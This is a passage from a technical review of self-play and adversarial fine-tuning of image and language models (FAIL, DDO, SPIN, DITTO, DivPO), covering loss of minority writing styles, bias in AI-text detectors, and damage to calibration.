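
The models discussed so far generate images from a fixed set of class labels or without labels. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used FLUX, which generates images from written prompts. FLUX is a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion models. They first fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on 13,000 images made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each prompt. They then trained it against a discriminator that learned to distinguish Gemini's images from FLUX's own.

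The study compared two ways of using the discriminator, FAIL-PD and FAIL-PG. In FAIL-PD, the gradient passes from the discriminator through the image into the generator, so it indicates how each image should change. In FAIL-PG, the generator receives only a score for each finished image and learns by reinforcement. A third method used DPO instead of a discriminator, with Gemini's image always chosen and FLUX's current image always rejected.

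| Training | Steps | Prompt following (UniGen-Bench) | Appearance (HPSv3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.84 | 8.71 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
| DPO, own image always rejected | 400 | 62.83 | 10.73 |
| FAIL-PD | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| FAIL-PD | 800 | 63.38 | 11.17 |
| FAIL-PG | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

Ma and colleagues attribute DPO's deficit against FAIL-PG partly to false negatives and partly to the discriminator's graded scores, which carry more information than DPO's fixed choice. False negatives can't be the only difference, because both versions of FAIL train their discriminator with the same blanket labels. DPO also improved substantially on ordinary fine-tuning and, after the same 400 steps, beat FAIL-PD on three of the paper's four measures.

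The adversarial training was fragile. FAIL-PG collapsed after about 450 steps, while FAIL-PD kept improving for 2,000 steps. Without an initial round of ordinary fine-tuning, both FAIL-PG and DPO could collapse within about 100 steps. Ma and colleagues tracked FAIL-PG's collapse with a reward model's score, which reflects quality, so the images may have become worse without becoming more alike.

They also used features from a separate vision model to measure the distance between 1,024 of Gemini's images and the images FLUX made for the same prompts. One such distance was 18.26 for the original model, 9.60 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.24 after 2,000 steps of FAIL-PD. So FLUX's images, taken as a whole, came to resemble Gemini's much more closely.

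That comparison is a weak measure of variety for a single prompt. Because the reference collection has only one image per prompt, a model could match it perfectly and still return the same picture every time a prompt was repeated. Ma and colleagues state that combining FAIL with a fixed reward model increases diversity, but they report no direct measure of it. The combination did reduce the reward model's side effects, such as weaker prompt following and oversaturated colours.

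### Why DDO and Neon may pull in opposite directions

Autoguidance, which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2024, helps to explain the difference. Like SIMS, it steers a model away from a second model during sampling, but the second model is a smaller or less thoroughly trained version of the first. Zheng and colleagues describe its effect on the distribution as

$$p_{\text{good}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{good}}(y)}{p_{\text{bad}}(y)}\right)^{w}.$$

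Autoguidance improved the FID of one 64×64-pixel ImageNet model from 1.58 to 1.01, close to the 0.97 that DDO reached by fine-tuning a model of the same size.

An undertrained model usually spreads its probability too widely, so moving away from it narrows the distribution. Moving away from a copy trained on a model's most typical samples broadens the distribution, because that copy is too narrow. DDO's formula has the same form, with the reference distribution as the good one and the old model as the bad one, so its effect depends on whether the old model was too broad or too narrow.

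The table shows what the formulas give for an invented model whose outputs are 88 percent common images, 10 percent rare ones and 2 percent garbled ones. In the same order, the weaker model's shares are 75, 15 and 10 percent, and the self-trained copy's are 92, 7 and 1 percent. The reference set has 90 percent common images, 10 percent rare ones and no garbled ones. Real methods only approximate these formulas.

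| Change | Common | Rare | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| Away from the weaker model, $w=1$ | 93.6% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Away from the self-trained copy, $w=1$ | 82.2% | 13.9% | 3.9% |
| DDO's ideal solution, $\beta=0.5$ | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

The self-trained copy had suppressed both rare and garbled images, so moving away from it brings back the rare ones but also nearly doubles the share of garbled ones. DDO can treat the two differently because only the rare ones occur in the reference set. If the reference set had contained 15 percent rare images, DDO would have raised their share to 21.5 percent.

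The experiments with VAR suggest that the two methods differ in this way. Developers normally run VAR with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between an image made for a given class and one made without a class. Stronger guidance raises precision and lowers recall. After Neon, the best guidance strength for the smaller VAR model rose from 1.25 to about 2.7, and FID fell from 3.30 to 2.01. At the original strength, Neon lowered FID only to 3.01. Neon seems to have broadened the distribution, so the model needed stronger guidance to narrow it.

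DDO had its largest effect on VAR without guidance. Zheng and colleagues also found that a heavier weight on the negatives tended to improve FID without guidance but could slightly worsen it with guidance. This would be expected if DDO did some of the narrowing that guidance does. Neither paper gives precision and recall for both methods on the same model, so the evidence for opposite effects remains indirect.

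### What carries over to text

Discrete outputs are not the main obstacle. VAR builds images from discrete tokens, as a language model does with text, and both DDO and Neon improved its FID. Ma and colleagues applied FAIL-PG to X-Omni, in which a language model generates image tokens. Its prompt-following score rose from 28.32 to 41.36 with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 54.24 with FAIL-PG. Only FAIL-PD needs gradients to pass from the discriminator into the output, which discrete tokens prevent.

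The reference sets differ more. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and ImageNet has roughly 1,300, so the data show which kinds of picture belong to a class and how common each kind is. SPIN's reference set has only one answer per prompt, and FAIL's has only one image per prompt. A language model trained with SPIN therefore has to infer the range of good answers to one prompt from single answers to many other prompts. This makes DDO's results on image classes better evidence about cases where a developer has many answers to each prompt than about self-play as researchers have practised it.

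Neon needs reference answers only to choose $w$. Its theory requires sampling that favours likely tokens, and developers often sample text this way. However, the loss of precision could do more harm in text. Raising the probability of unlikely tokens would make both rare phrasings and wrong digits more common, and a single wrong digit can make an otherwise correct solution wrong.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation*, used DDO on text. Diffusion language models begin with a fully masked answer and fill in several tokens at each step. They trained a student model to finish in fewer steps, using a slower teacher's outputs as the reference set and samples from a frozen copy of the student as negatives. They chose DDO so that the student would concentrate on the teacher's most probable answers.

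On mathematics problems, the student trained with DDO had higher entropy at the fully masked stage than one trained by maximum likelihood, and much lower entropy afterwards. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as broad exploration followed by sharper refinement. If the early tokens determine a solution's approach, the student could keep several approaches while writing each one more uniformly. If they determine only minor details, the lower entropy later would mean fewer distinct solutions. Average entropy at each stage can't distinguish these cases. A direct test would have to compare many complete solutions to the same problem.

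## Are minority styles lost?

Labelling all of a model's outputs as negatives should help some minority styles and eliminate others. The effect on a style depends on how common it is in the reference set compared with the model's output, and on whether it can be distinguished from the model's own habits during training. Almost no experiments have tracked a named style through training, so most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as detecting AI-written text, training search engines and imitating a single writer.

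### Which styles are at risk

The shares in this table are invented.

| Style | Share of reference set | Share of model's output | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the reference set, rare in the model | 10% | 1% | Up |
| Rare in both | 0.1% | 0.1% | None on average, but large swings by chance |
| Present only in the model | 0% | 5% | Down to zero |
| Human style that resembles the model's habits | 5% | 5% | None if training can separate it from those habits, otherwise down |

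A style that the model neglects gets ten positive labels for every negative one, so training should bring it back. Models do neglect some styles. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 expert native speakers of nine languages to tell human from machine text, and the experts were right 87.6 percent of the time on average. The machine text often lacked regional, cultural and religious nuance, and the human text varied more in length, structure and tone. Describing these differences in the prompt helped in over half of the cases, but cultural nuance and variety remained difficult. The best sign that training can close such a gap comes from VARL, which kept stories close to the human mix of tones and genres.

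When a style is rare in both the reference set and the model's output, its positive and negative labels balance only on average. In 50,000 answers from each source, a style with a 0.1 percent share should appear about 50 times, give or take 7. Chance could easily produce 45 examples in the reference set and 55 in the model's output. With SPIN's exponent of 10, the ideal solution would then make the style about seven times rarer, and the opposite draw would make it about seven times more common. A comparable chance imbalance would change the share of a 10 percent style by less than a fifth. The squeezing effect also pushes the rare style's share down. The published experiments can't confirm any of this, because the self-play studies didn't track styles and a style with a 1 percent share would appear in only about two of VARL's 200 test stories.

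When a style appears only in the model's output, every example of it is labeled negative, as with the stories in dialect. Correcting for false negatives doesn't prevent the style from being lost. Ma, Zhao and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect. When they trained a model to write like one person, it assigned lower probability to texts by similar people.

The remaining danger is to people whose writing resembles the model's. Suppose 15 percent of reference answers are boilerplate and 5 percent are plain English by second-language writers, while the model's output is 60 percent boilerplate and 5 percent plain English. An ideal discriminator gives the plain answers a score of 0.5. A discriminator that relies only on how predictable the wording is can't separate them from boilerplate, so it gives both a score of 20/85, or 0.24, and everything else 0.70. It stops pushing the model away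 from predictable answers when they make up 20 percent of the model's output, and the model could reach that point by keeping some boilerplate and dropping plain English altogether.

### What AI-text detectors get wrong

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. Their false positives, which are human texts labeled as machine-written, show which human styles a discriminator might confuse with a model's. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, gives an average false-positive rate of 61.22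 percent for the TOEFL essays. Of those 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

The essays that all seven detectors flagged were especially easy for a language model to predict. False positives fell when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and rose when it simplified the American essays.

The larger studies that followed found a less consistent bias. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students, about a quarter of whom were learning English. Most detectors were more likely to label the learners' essays as machine-written, but learner status was a statistically significant and meaningful predictor for only four. Desklib, the most accurate detector on a benchmark of similar essays, gave learners and other students average scores that differed by only 0.001.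 Most detectors flagged poorer students' essays less often than those of better-off students, so disadvantage didn't always raise the risk of being flagged.

Results are also mixed for other groups of writers. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared Reddit posts from autism forums with posts from general ones. When all posts were cut to 300 words, an old detector for GPT-2 flagged 1.7 percent of the autism-forum posts and 1.2 percent of the general ones. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, report large gaps between English dialects on four detectors. The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because they claim to score only human texts but also report precision, which normally requires both human and AI texts. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not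 be biased against non-native writers.

Comparisons between groups also mix style with topic and setting. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing non-native speakers' academic manuscripts before and after professional editing. The table gives false-positive rates for five of their 13 detectors on manuscripts from before ChatGPT was widely used.

| Detector | Original manuscripts | Edited manuscripts |
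|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made the text score as more human on MAGE and more machine-like on Fast-DetectGPT. So style affects detector scores even when the author and content stay the same, but the direction of the effect depends on the detector.

Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that trained detectors rely heavily on "typicality", roughly how predictable a text is to a language model. One detector gave the median formal essay by a native speaker a 99.5 percent probability of being AI-written. Correcting the grammar of non-native essays raised their scores by 15 to 21 percentage points, whereas Liang and colleagues reduced false positives by making non-native essays sound more native. Both results are possible because richer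 vocabulary can make a text less predictable, while corrected grammar makes it more predictable.

Smirnov found that when human and machine texts matched in typicality, a detector's score for recognising unfamiliar models fell from 0.85 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, but stayed at 0.99 for familiar sources. This is the study's most useful result for training, because a commercial detector has to recognise models it wasn't trained on, whereas the discriminator in VARL keeps training on the current model's output. VARL's discriminator can therefore learn finer differences and should be less likely to penalise all predictable prose. Smirnov also found that the bias against formal writing disappeared as a score approached a true density ratio, which an ideal discriminator computes.

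The published false-positive rates therefore don't predict how much training would reduce a model's use of a style. They would matter more if a developer used a fixed, off-the-shelf detector as the reward. A model trained that way would learn to avoid whatever the detector flags, even in styles it already used as often as humans do.

### Rejecting text by its source

Finer differences bring a separate risk because many have nothing to do with quality. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from search engines. The researchers trained retrievers, models that score how well a document answers a query. Each training example pairs a relevant document with "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't answer the query. Developers usually take these from a collection of real documents, but a language model can also write them.

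Zhang and colleagues clustered the embeddings of relevant documents, real negatives and generated negatives for 2,000 queries. About 24 percent of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives, while neither of the other two types formed clusters of its own. A classifier could reject every document in those clusters because it was generated, without checking whether it answered the query.

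The table gives ranking scores out of 100 on four benchmarks.

| Negatives used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated documents | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |

With generated negatives alone, every negative was machine-written and every positive was real, as in blanket labelling against human text. The retriever could lower its loss by learning to recognise machine writing, which is useless when all the documents to be ranked are real. Some of the generated negatives were also vague or off topic, so this shortcut may not explain the whole failure. When Zhang and colleagues mixed generated and real negatives, the generated ones soon contributed almost nothing to the loss, but their gradients remained large and pointed less and less towards judging relevance.

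A shortcut like this could penalise a style for its surface features during a generator's training. Suppose half of a model's answers use bullet points, compared with 2 percent of the reference answers. A discriminator that relies on bullet points gives every such answer a score of 0.04, so a good set of assembly instructions scores as low as a padded list. The shortcut could also delay the return of neglected styles. While bullet points are enough to identify most of the model's answers, the discriminator gains little from learning that dialect is missing.

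Self-play has an advantage over the retrieval setting in that the model can stop overusing bullet points, which will then no longer identify its next samples, whereas the retriever's negatives stayed the same throughout. To repair those negatives, Zhang and colleagues had the language model break one specific requirement of the query at a time, and they added a training term that made the source harder to infer from the scores. This beat training on real negatives on all four benchmarks. VARL had a similar safeguard, since its discriminator received notes about each story instead of the story itself.

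### Learning one writer's style

The most favourable evidence comes from DITTO, which teaches a model a minority style by using all of the model's own outputs as negatives. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) treated seven texts by one author as better than anything the model wrote.

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the author's texts.
2. Let the model write several answers to the same prompts.
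3. Rank the author's texts first, the newest model's answers next and older versions' answers last.
4. Train with DPO on pairs drawn from this ranking, then sample again.

Seventy percent of the pairs compared the author's text with the newest answers, 20 percent compared it with older ones, and 10 percent compared newer answers with older answers. The frozen model in the DPO loss stayed the same throughout, whereas SPIN replaces it every round.

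Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B for each of 20 authors. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, author's texts in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, author's texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
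| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

People also preferred DITTO. Sixteen participants each supplied four sample emails, then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8 percent of its comparisons, while ordinary fine-tuning won 55.5 percent.

SPIN also labels all of the model's answers as rejected, yet it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so the labels alone can't explain DITTO's success. When Shaikh and colleagues drew all the negatives at the start, DITTO's win rate on emails and blogs fell from 70.1 to 57.3 percent. When they updated the frozen model as SPIN does, it fell to 45.8 percent, which they suspect was due to overfitting.

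Overshoot may contribute as well. If a developer keeps the frozen model $p_0$ fixed and refreshes the negatives continually, the argument behind SPIN's theorem gives a different resting point:

$$p(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{data}}(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}\,p_0(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

This is a compromise between the reference distribution and the frozen model, weighted heavily towards the reference when $\beta$ is small. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a style with a 10 percent share of the reference set and 1 percent of the frozen model's output would end at 8.2 percent. One exact round of SPIN with the same $\beta$ would raise it to almost 100 percent. DITTO only approximates the continual version, and it can't learn a whole distribution from seven texts per author. Still, the formula shows why fresh negatives might protect against overshoot.

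DITTO shows that a model can learn a style it rarely used from a few examples, with all of its own outputs treated as negatives. It doesn't show that one model can keep several styles, because each reference set contained only one author and training was meant to suppress all other styles. Covering 20 authors required 20 separately trained copies of the model. Each copy may have become narrower while the collection became more varied.

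### Choosing which outputs to reject

A developer who wants one model to keep many styles can change how the preferred and rejected answers are selected for training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which takes both answers in each pair from the model's own outputs. A reward model scores a batch of answers for quality. DivPO then selects the rarest of the good answers as the preferred one and the most common of the poor answers as the rejected one. An answer can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability or if it uses words that seldom occur in the batch.

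In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted to generate a fictional person's first name, home city and job. Before DivPO training, the model produced the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. The table shows results for 10,000 outputs, with word frequency as DivPO's measure of rarity. Lanchantin and colleagues report the first two columns, and multiplying them gives the approximate counts in the third.

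| Training | Valid outputs | Distinct values per valid output | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO, samples drawn once | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,000 |
| DPO, fresh samples | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO, samples drawn once | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,400 |
| DivPO, fresh samples | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

DPO on samples drawn once reduced variety when measured in percentages, but it nearly doubled the number of distinct valid answers, because the original model failed to produce a valid answer more than half the time. DivPO did much better on both measures.

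The gains were smaller on longer outputs. In a test on one-paragraph stories, a moderate DivPO setting raised the number of distinct words from 766 for the original model to 814, while DPO lowered it to 708. The quality score was 0.1600 for DivPO, 0.1609 for the original and 0.1638 for DPO. Stronger settings produced more variety and lower quality.

DivPO can incidentally protect minority styles. If the reward model wrongly gives a dialect low scores, ordinary DPO may reject an answer in that dialect as the worst one. DivPO rejects the most common low-scoring answer, so it would usually leave a rare dialect alone. But it can't recover a style that the model never samples, and it doesn't account for how common a style is among people, so it treats a rare answer about an improbable job the same as one in a neglected dialect.

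Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) go further in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, aiming for the highest entropy that still meets a quality target. In the ideal solution of their simplest version, equally good answers are equally likely. This would protect rare phrasings, but a style's total share of the output would depend on how many good answers can be written in it, so it might not match the style's share of human writing.

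### Losses that favour coverage

Another option is to change how much each reference answer counts. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, study this through precision and recall, the measures of quality and coverage also used for image models. They add a graded form of recall,

$$\beta_\lambda=\sum_y\min\big(p(y),\,q(y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $p$ is the reference distribution, $q$ is the model and $\lambda$ sets how severely the measure treats under-represented outputs. If a style falls from 10 percent to 1 percent of the output, graded recall with $\lambda=1$ falls from 1 to 0.91, whereas simple recall doesn't change.

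Verine and colleagues show that raising the sampling temperature often lowers recall, even though it seems an obvious way to increase it. At most points in a text only a few tokens are acceptable, and a higher temperature gives more probability to all the others. Suppose each token of a 200-token answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being unacceptable. About 82 percent of answers then have no unacceptable tokens. If a higher temperature raises the chance to 0.5 percent, that share falls to 37 percent, and the model covers every style less well.

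They also find that several existing losses favour precision at the expense of recall. Trunc skips the reference samples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. GOLD multiplies each reference token's loss by the square root of its probability under the model, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1 and one with a probability of 0.81 gets 0.9. Both would give little or no weight to the styles that the model has nearly lost. Verine and colleagues designed versions that favour recall, and these improved recall in most of their experiments. A developer can then lower the temperature to regain precision.

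These losses don't use the model's own outputs as negatives. A developer could use a recall-oriented loss in self-play instead of the usual likelihood term. This would most strongly reinforce the reference answers that the model is becoming less likely to produce.

### Planting styles at known rates

Experimenters could test directly whether minority styles are lost by setting how often each style appears in the reference set and in the model's outputs, then counting the styles in the outputs after each round of training. They could write one set of answers, rewrite each in several styles and ask readers to confirm that the versions are equally good. They would then fine-tune a model on a mixture of these versions to set its starting rates, and build a reference set with different rates.

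The styles should include one of each kind at risk. To test a style that resembles the model's habits, the experimenters could plant one with a surface feature that the model overuses, such as bullet points, and another at the same rates without it. If only the style with bullet points declines, training has penalised it for that feature. If a style that is rare in both places declines in nearly every run, squeezing is a likely cause, whereas rises in some runs and falls in others would point to chance.

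The comparison needs to include a model fine-tuned on the same reference answers without negatives, and another trained with good answers removed from the negatives. It should also test more than one value of $\beta$, because overshoot can make a style's share rise in one round and fall in the next. In 10,000 samples, a style with a 1 percent share should appear about 100 times, give or take 10, so it would be easy to see if that share halved.

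Counting styles could still miss changes within them. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained image models on a mixture of real pictures and the previous model's output. After six rounds in one experiment, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The experiment used model outputs as positive examples, so it doesn't show what negatives would do. But a model trained on negatives might similarly keep a dialect's best-known words and lose its grammar, and a classifier that looks for those words would miss the change.

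## Does it damage calibration?

Training against self-generated negatives may make a language model overconfident in its factual answers. This is an inference from the available measurements, which come from related methods such as ordinary preference training. Even a model that reproduces the styles of its reference set in the right proportions can misjudge how likely its factual answers are to be correct.

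### Four kinds of miscalibration

Hu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of miscalibration, each a mismatch between something a model produces and its target.

| Kind | What should match | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Samples and a distribution named in the prompt | A model correctly repeats that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time but doesn't produce heads at that rate |
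| Semantic | Confidence in a claim and how often such claims are right | A model confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The range of outputs and a reference distribution of valid ones | A model reduces the speech of Black characters to a few stock words |
| Metacognitive | A model's estimate of its own competence and its actual success | A model spends a thousand tokens reasoning about 2 + 3 |

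Blanket labels act most directly on distributional calibration, since training with them compares the model's range of outputs with that of the reference set. Their effect on other kinds of calibration depends on what the reference answers contain. If the reference answers to requests for a random number came from a model that usually picks 7, training would pass on that preference. Reference answers also show when their author declined to answer, but the trained model may have different gaps in knowledge. Hu and colleagues describe a related dilemma in which teaching a model to say it doesn't know can make it decline questions it could answer, while training it only on correct answers forces it to guess.

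### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure semantic calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use ten bins and the formula

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

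where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 42 of them (70 percent) right. It gives the other 40 with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 (60 percent) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12.

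A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. This model got 66 answers right, so if it had stated 66 percent confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but users couldn't have told which answers to trust. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to reduce its calibration error. The error fell almost to zero, but accuracy on four-option questions fell to 25 percent, the level of random guessing.

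Results also depend on how researchers define confidence. Some use the probability a model assigns to its chosen option, and others ask the model to write a percentage.

### Why a good discriminator isn't enough

A discriminator estimates where a sample came from, not whether it is true. Its score, the model's distribution over outputs, and the model's confidence in a factual answer are separate quantities, so any one can be accurate while another is badly wrong.

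Suppose the reference set contains correct answers to 1,000 questions, each with a stated confidence of 95 percent. The model also states 95 percent every time but gets only 600 answers right. An ideal discriminator that can check the answers gives a correct one a score of 1,000/1,600, or 0.625, and a wrong one a score of 0. Both scores are exactly right, but the model's ECE is 0.35. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer better, the comparison does not push it to lower its stated confidence. Stating the accurate figure of 60 percent would reduce its score, because no reference answer states that confidence.

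In self-play, the model itself acts as the discriminator, but the same gap remains. In the earlier example of formal and casual letters, the implicit classifier is equally accurate whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 0.1, but casual letters reach their target share only when $\lambda$ is 1.

A model can match the reference distribution perfectly and still have poorly calibrated confidence. If 80 percent of the reference answers to a question repeat a popular misconception, the model will give that misconception a probability of 0.8, even though it is false.

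Matching the distribution of reference answers does help calibration if those answers are correct and the model's probability for an answer serves as its confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues prove that a model has an ECE of zero if its probabilities match the distribution of correct answers. But training can overshoot that distribution and make calibration worse. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 60 percent of which have the answer yes. It would be calibrated if it gave yes a probability of 0.60, but it starts at 0.55. One exact round of SPIN with $\lambda=0.1$ would raise this to 0.90, and the ECE would rise from 0.05 to 0.30. If it started at 0.65, it would end up giving no a probability of 0.82 and be right only 40 percent of the time. Real training stops well before the exact solution, so these figures show the direction of the risk but not its size.

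### What the Southampton pair teaches

Chen and colleagues' pair about commuting in Southampton seems to teach the model to admit uncertainty. After one round of SPIN, the model replaced its invented percentages with a disclaimer like the one in the reference answer.

It still made an unsupported factual claim, though, now naming public transport as the most popular choice "based on previous reports" that it didn't identify. The original answer, which put cars first at 55 percent, was also unsupported but may have been closer to the truth, since most English commuters outside London drive.

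In the Horsham example, the model's answers may even have become less cautious. According to the original model's answer, its supposed source gave no exact growth rates, but after three rounds the answer quoted exact rates right after its disclaimer.

A third example shows a gain in correctness. The question was whether two addresses in Bonn are the same place. The original model wrongly answered yes, and after one round it still answered yes and added an invented story about the institute's relocation. It expressed no doubt either time. After the second and third rounds it correctly answered no.

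A disclaimer conveys uncertainty only if it appears more often when the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions about English towns correctly. If it adds a disclaimer to 40 of the wrong answers and 5 of the correct ones, readers can use the disclaimer as a warning. If it adds one to 30 of each, it still sounds cautious, but the disclaimers don't help readers decide which answers to check.

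SPIN rewards disclaimers where the reference author used them, whether or not the trained model knows the answer. The model can therefore learn to add a disclaimer whenever it is asked about current local statistics. This is partly an improvement, because the model has no access to current statistics either. But the model doesn't learn to distinguish the towns it knows about from those it doesn't. Three published examples are too few to show how closely SPIN's disclaimers correspond to the model's errors. Testing that would require many questions with known answers.

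### What the TruthfulQA gain can show

SPIN's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, rose from 43.73 to 49.18 after one round and 55.17 after two, then stayed at about 54.9. Chen and colleagues used a version that measures how much probability the model assigns to the true answers in a fixed set of true and false ones, without asking the model to state its confidence.

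A model can raise this score by becoming overconfident. Suppose each question has one true and one false answer, and a model prefers the true one 60 percent of the time. If it always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. If training raises that probability to 0.9 without changing which answers the model prefers, the score rises to 58 percent, but the ECE also rises from 0 to 0.30. Overconfidence probably doesn't account for the whole 11-point gain, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from a real shift towards true answers.

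The gain also appears without self-generated negatives. DPO on answers ranked by GPT-4 brought the same starting model to 55.19, and applying the same DPO to the SPIN model raised its score to 60.07. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the reference dialogues reached only 44.39. So the preference loss seems to matter more than the reference answers alone or the source of the negatives.

### Overconfidence after preference training

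The loss of calibration in preference training became widely known through OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. According to Xiao, Hou and colleagues, language models are typically well calibrated after pre-training but become poorly calibrated after training on human preferences. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer letter.

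The table gives the ECE before and after two repairs. In each cell, the first figure is for new questions from the three collections used in the repair, and the second is for ARC-Challenge, a separate set of school science questions.

| Model and preference training | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, DPO | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
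| Vicuna-7B, human feedback | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Xiao, Hou and colleagues describe the problem as universal, but they chose these models partly for their poor calibration. The official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so preference training doesn't always cause this much damage.

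They attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 60 percent of people prefer one answer and 40 percent another, a model's probabilities should partly reflect that split, but preference training tends to move nearly all the relative probability to the chosen answer. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

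Always labeling the model's output as worse than the reference answer might make this worse, because no individual pair can then show disagreement about which answer is better. Opposing labels can still balance out across similar answers, if some are preferred and others rejected.

### Repairing the probabilities

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the constant by testing the model on questions with known answers.

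Calibration-aware fine-tuning instead trains the model on correct answers. Xiao, Hou and colleagues used 3,000 multiple-choice questions and an ordinary likelihood loss on the correct letter, with no negatives. On new questions from the same collections, this gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all four models. Accuracy also rose slightly on these questions. On ARC-Challenge, ECE was much lower than with temperature scaling for OLMo and Mistral, about the same for Tulu, and slightly higher for Vicuna.

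A second version also trained the model to predict the text of the questions and added an explicit penalty on calibration error. For the Tulu model, this raised accuracy from 62 to 83 percent but left the ECE at 0.090, well above the simpler version's 0.024. Choosing between the two versions means trading calibration against accuracy. None of these tests covers freely written answers.

A single temperature may also correct calibration less well if the damage differs between tasks. In Yuan's DPO experiment, the log-probability of correct outputs fell by 0.15 per token when the model extracted details from company filings and by 1.04 when it wrote structured tool calls. It fell even more for category labels. Yuan did not measure ECE, but a temperature chosen for one of these tasks could easily be wrong for another.

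### Rewarding honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trains a model to answer a question and then state its confidence $q$, a number between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, stating 60 percent confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100 percent gives 0.20. When the stated confidence matches the answer's chance of being right, the expected reward is the square of that chance, so the model maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

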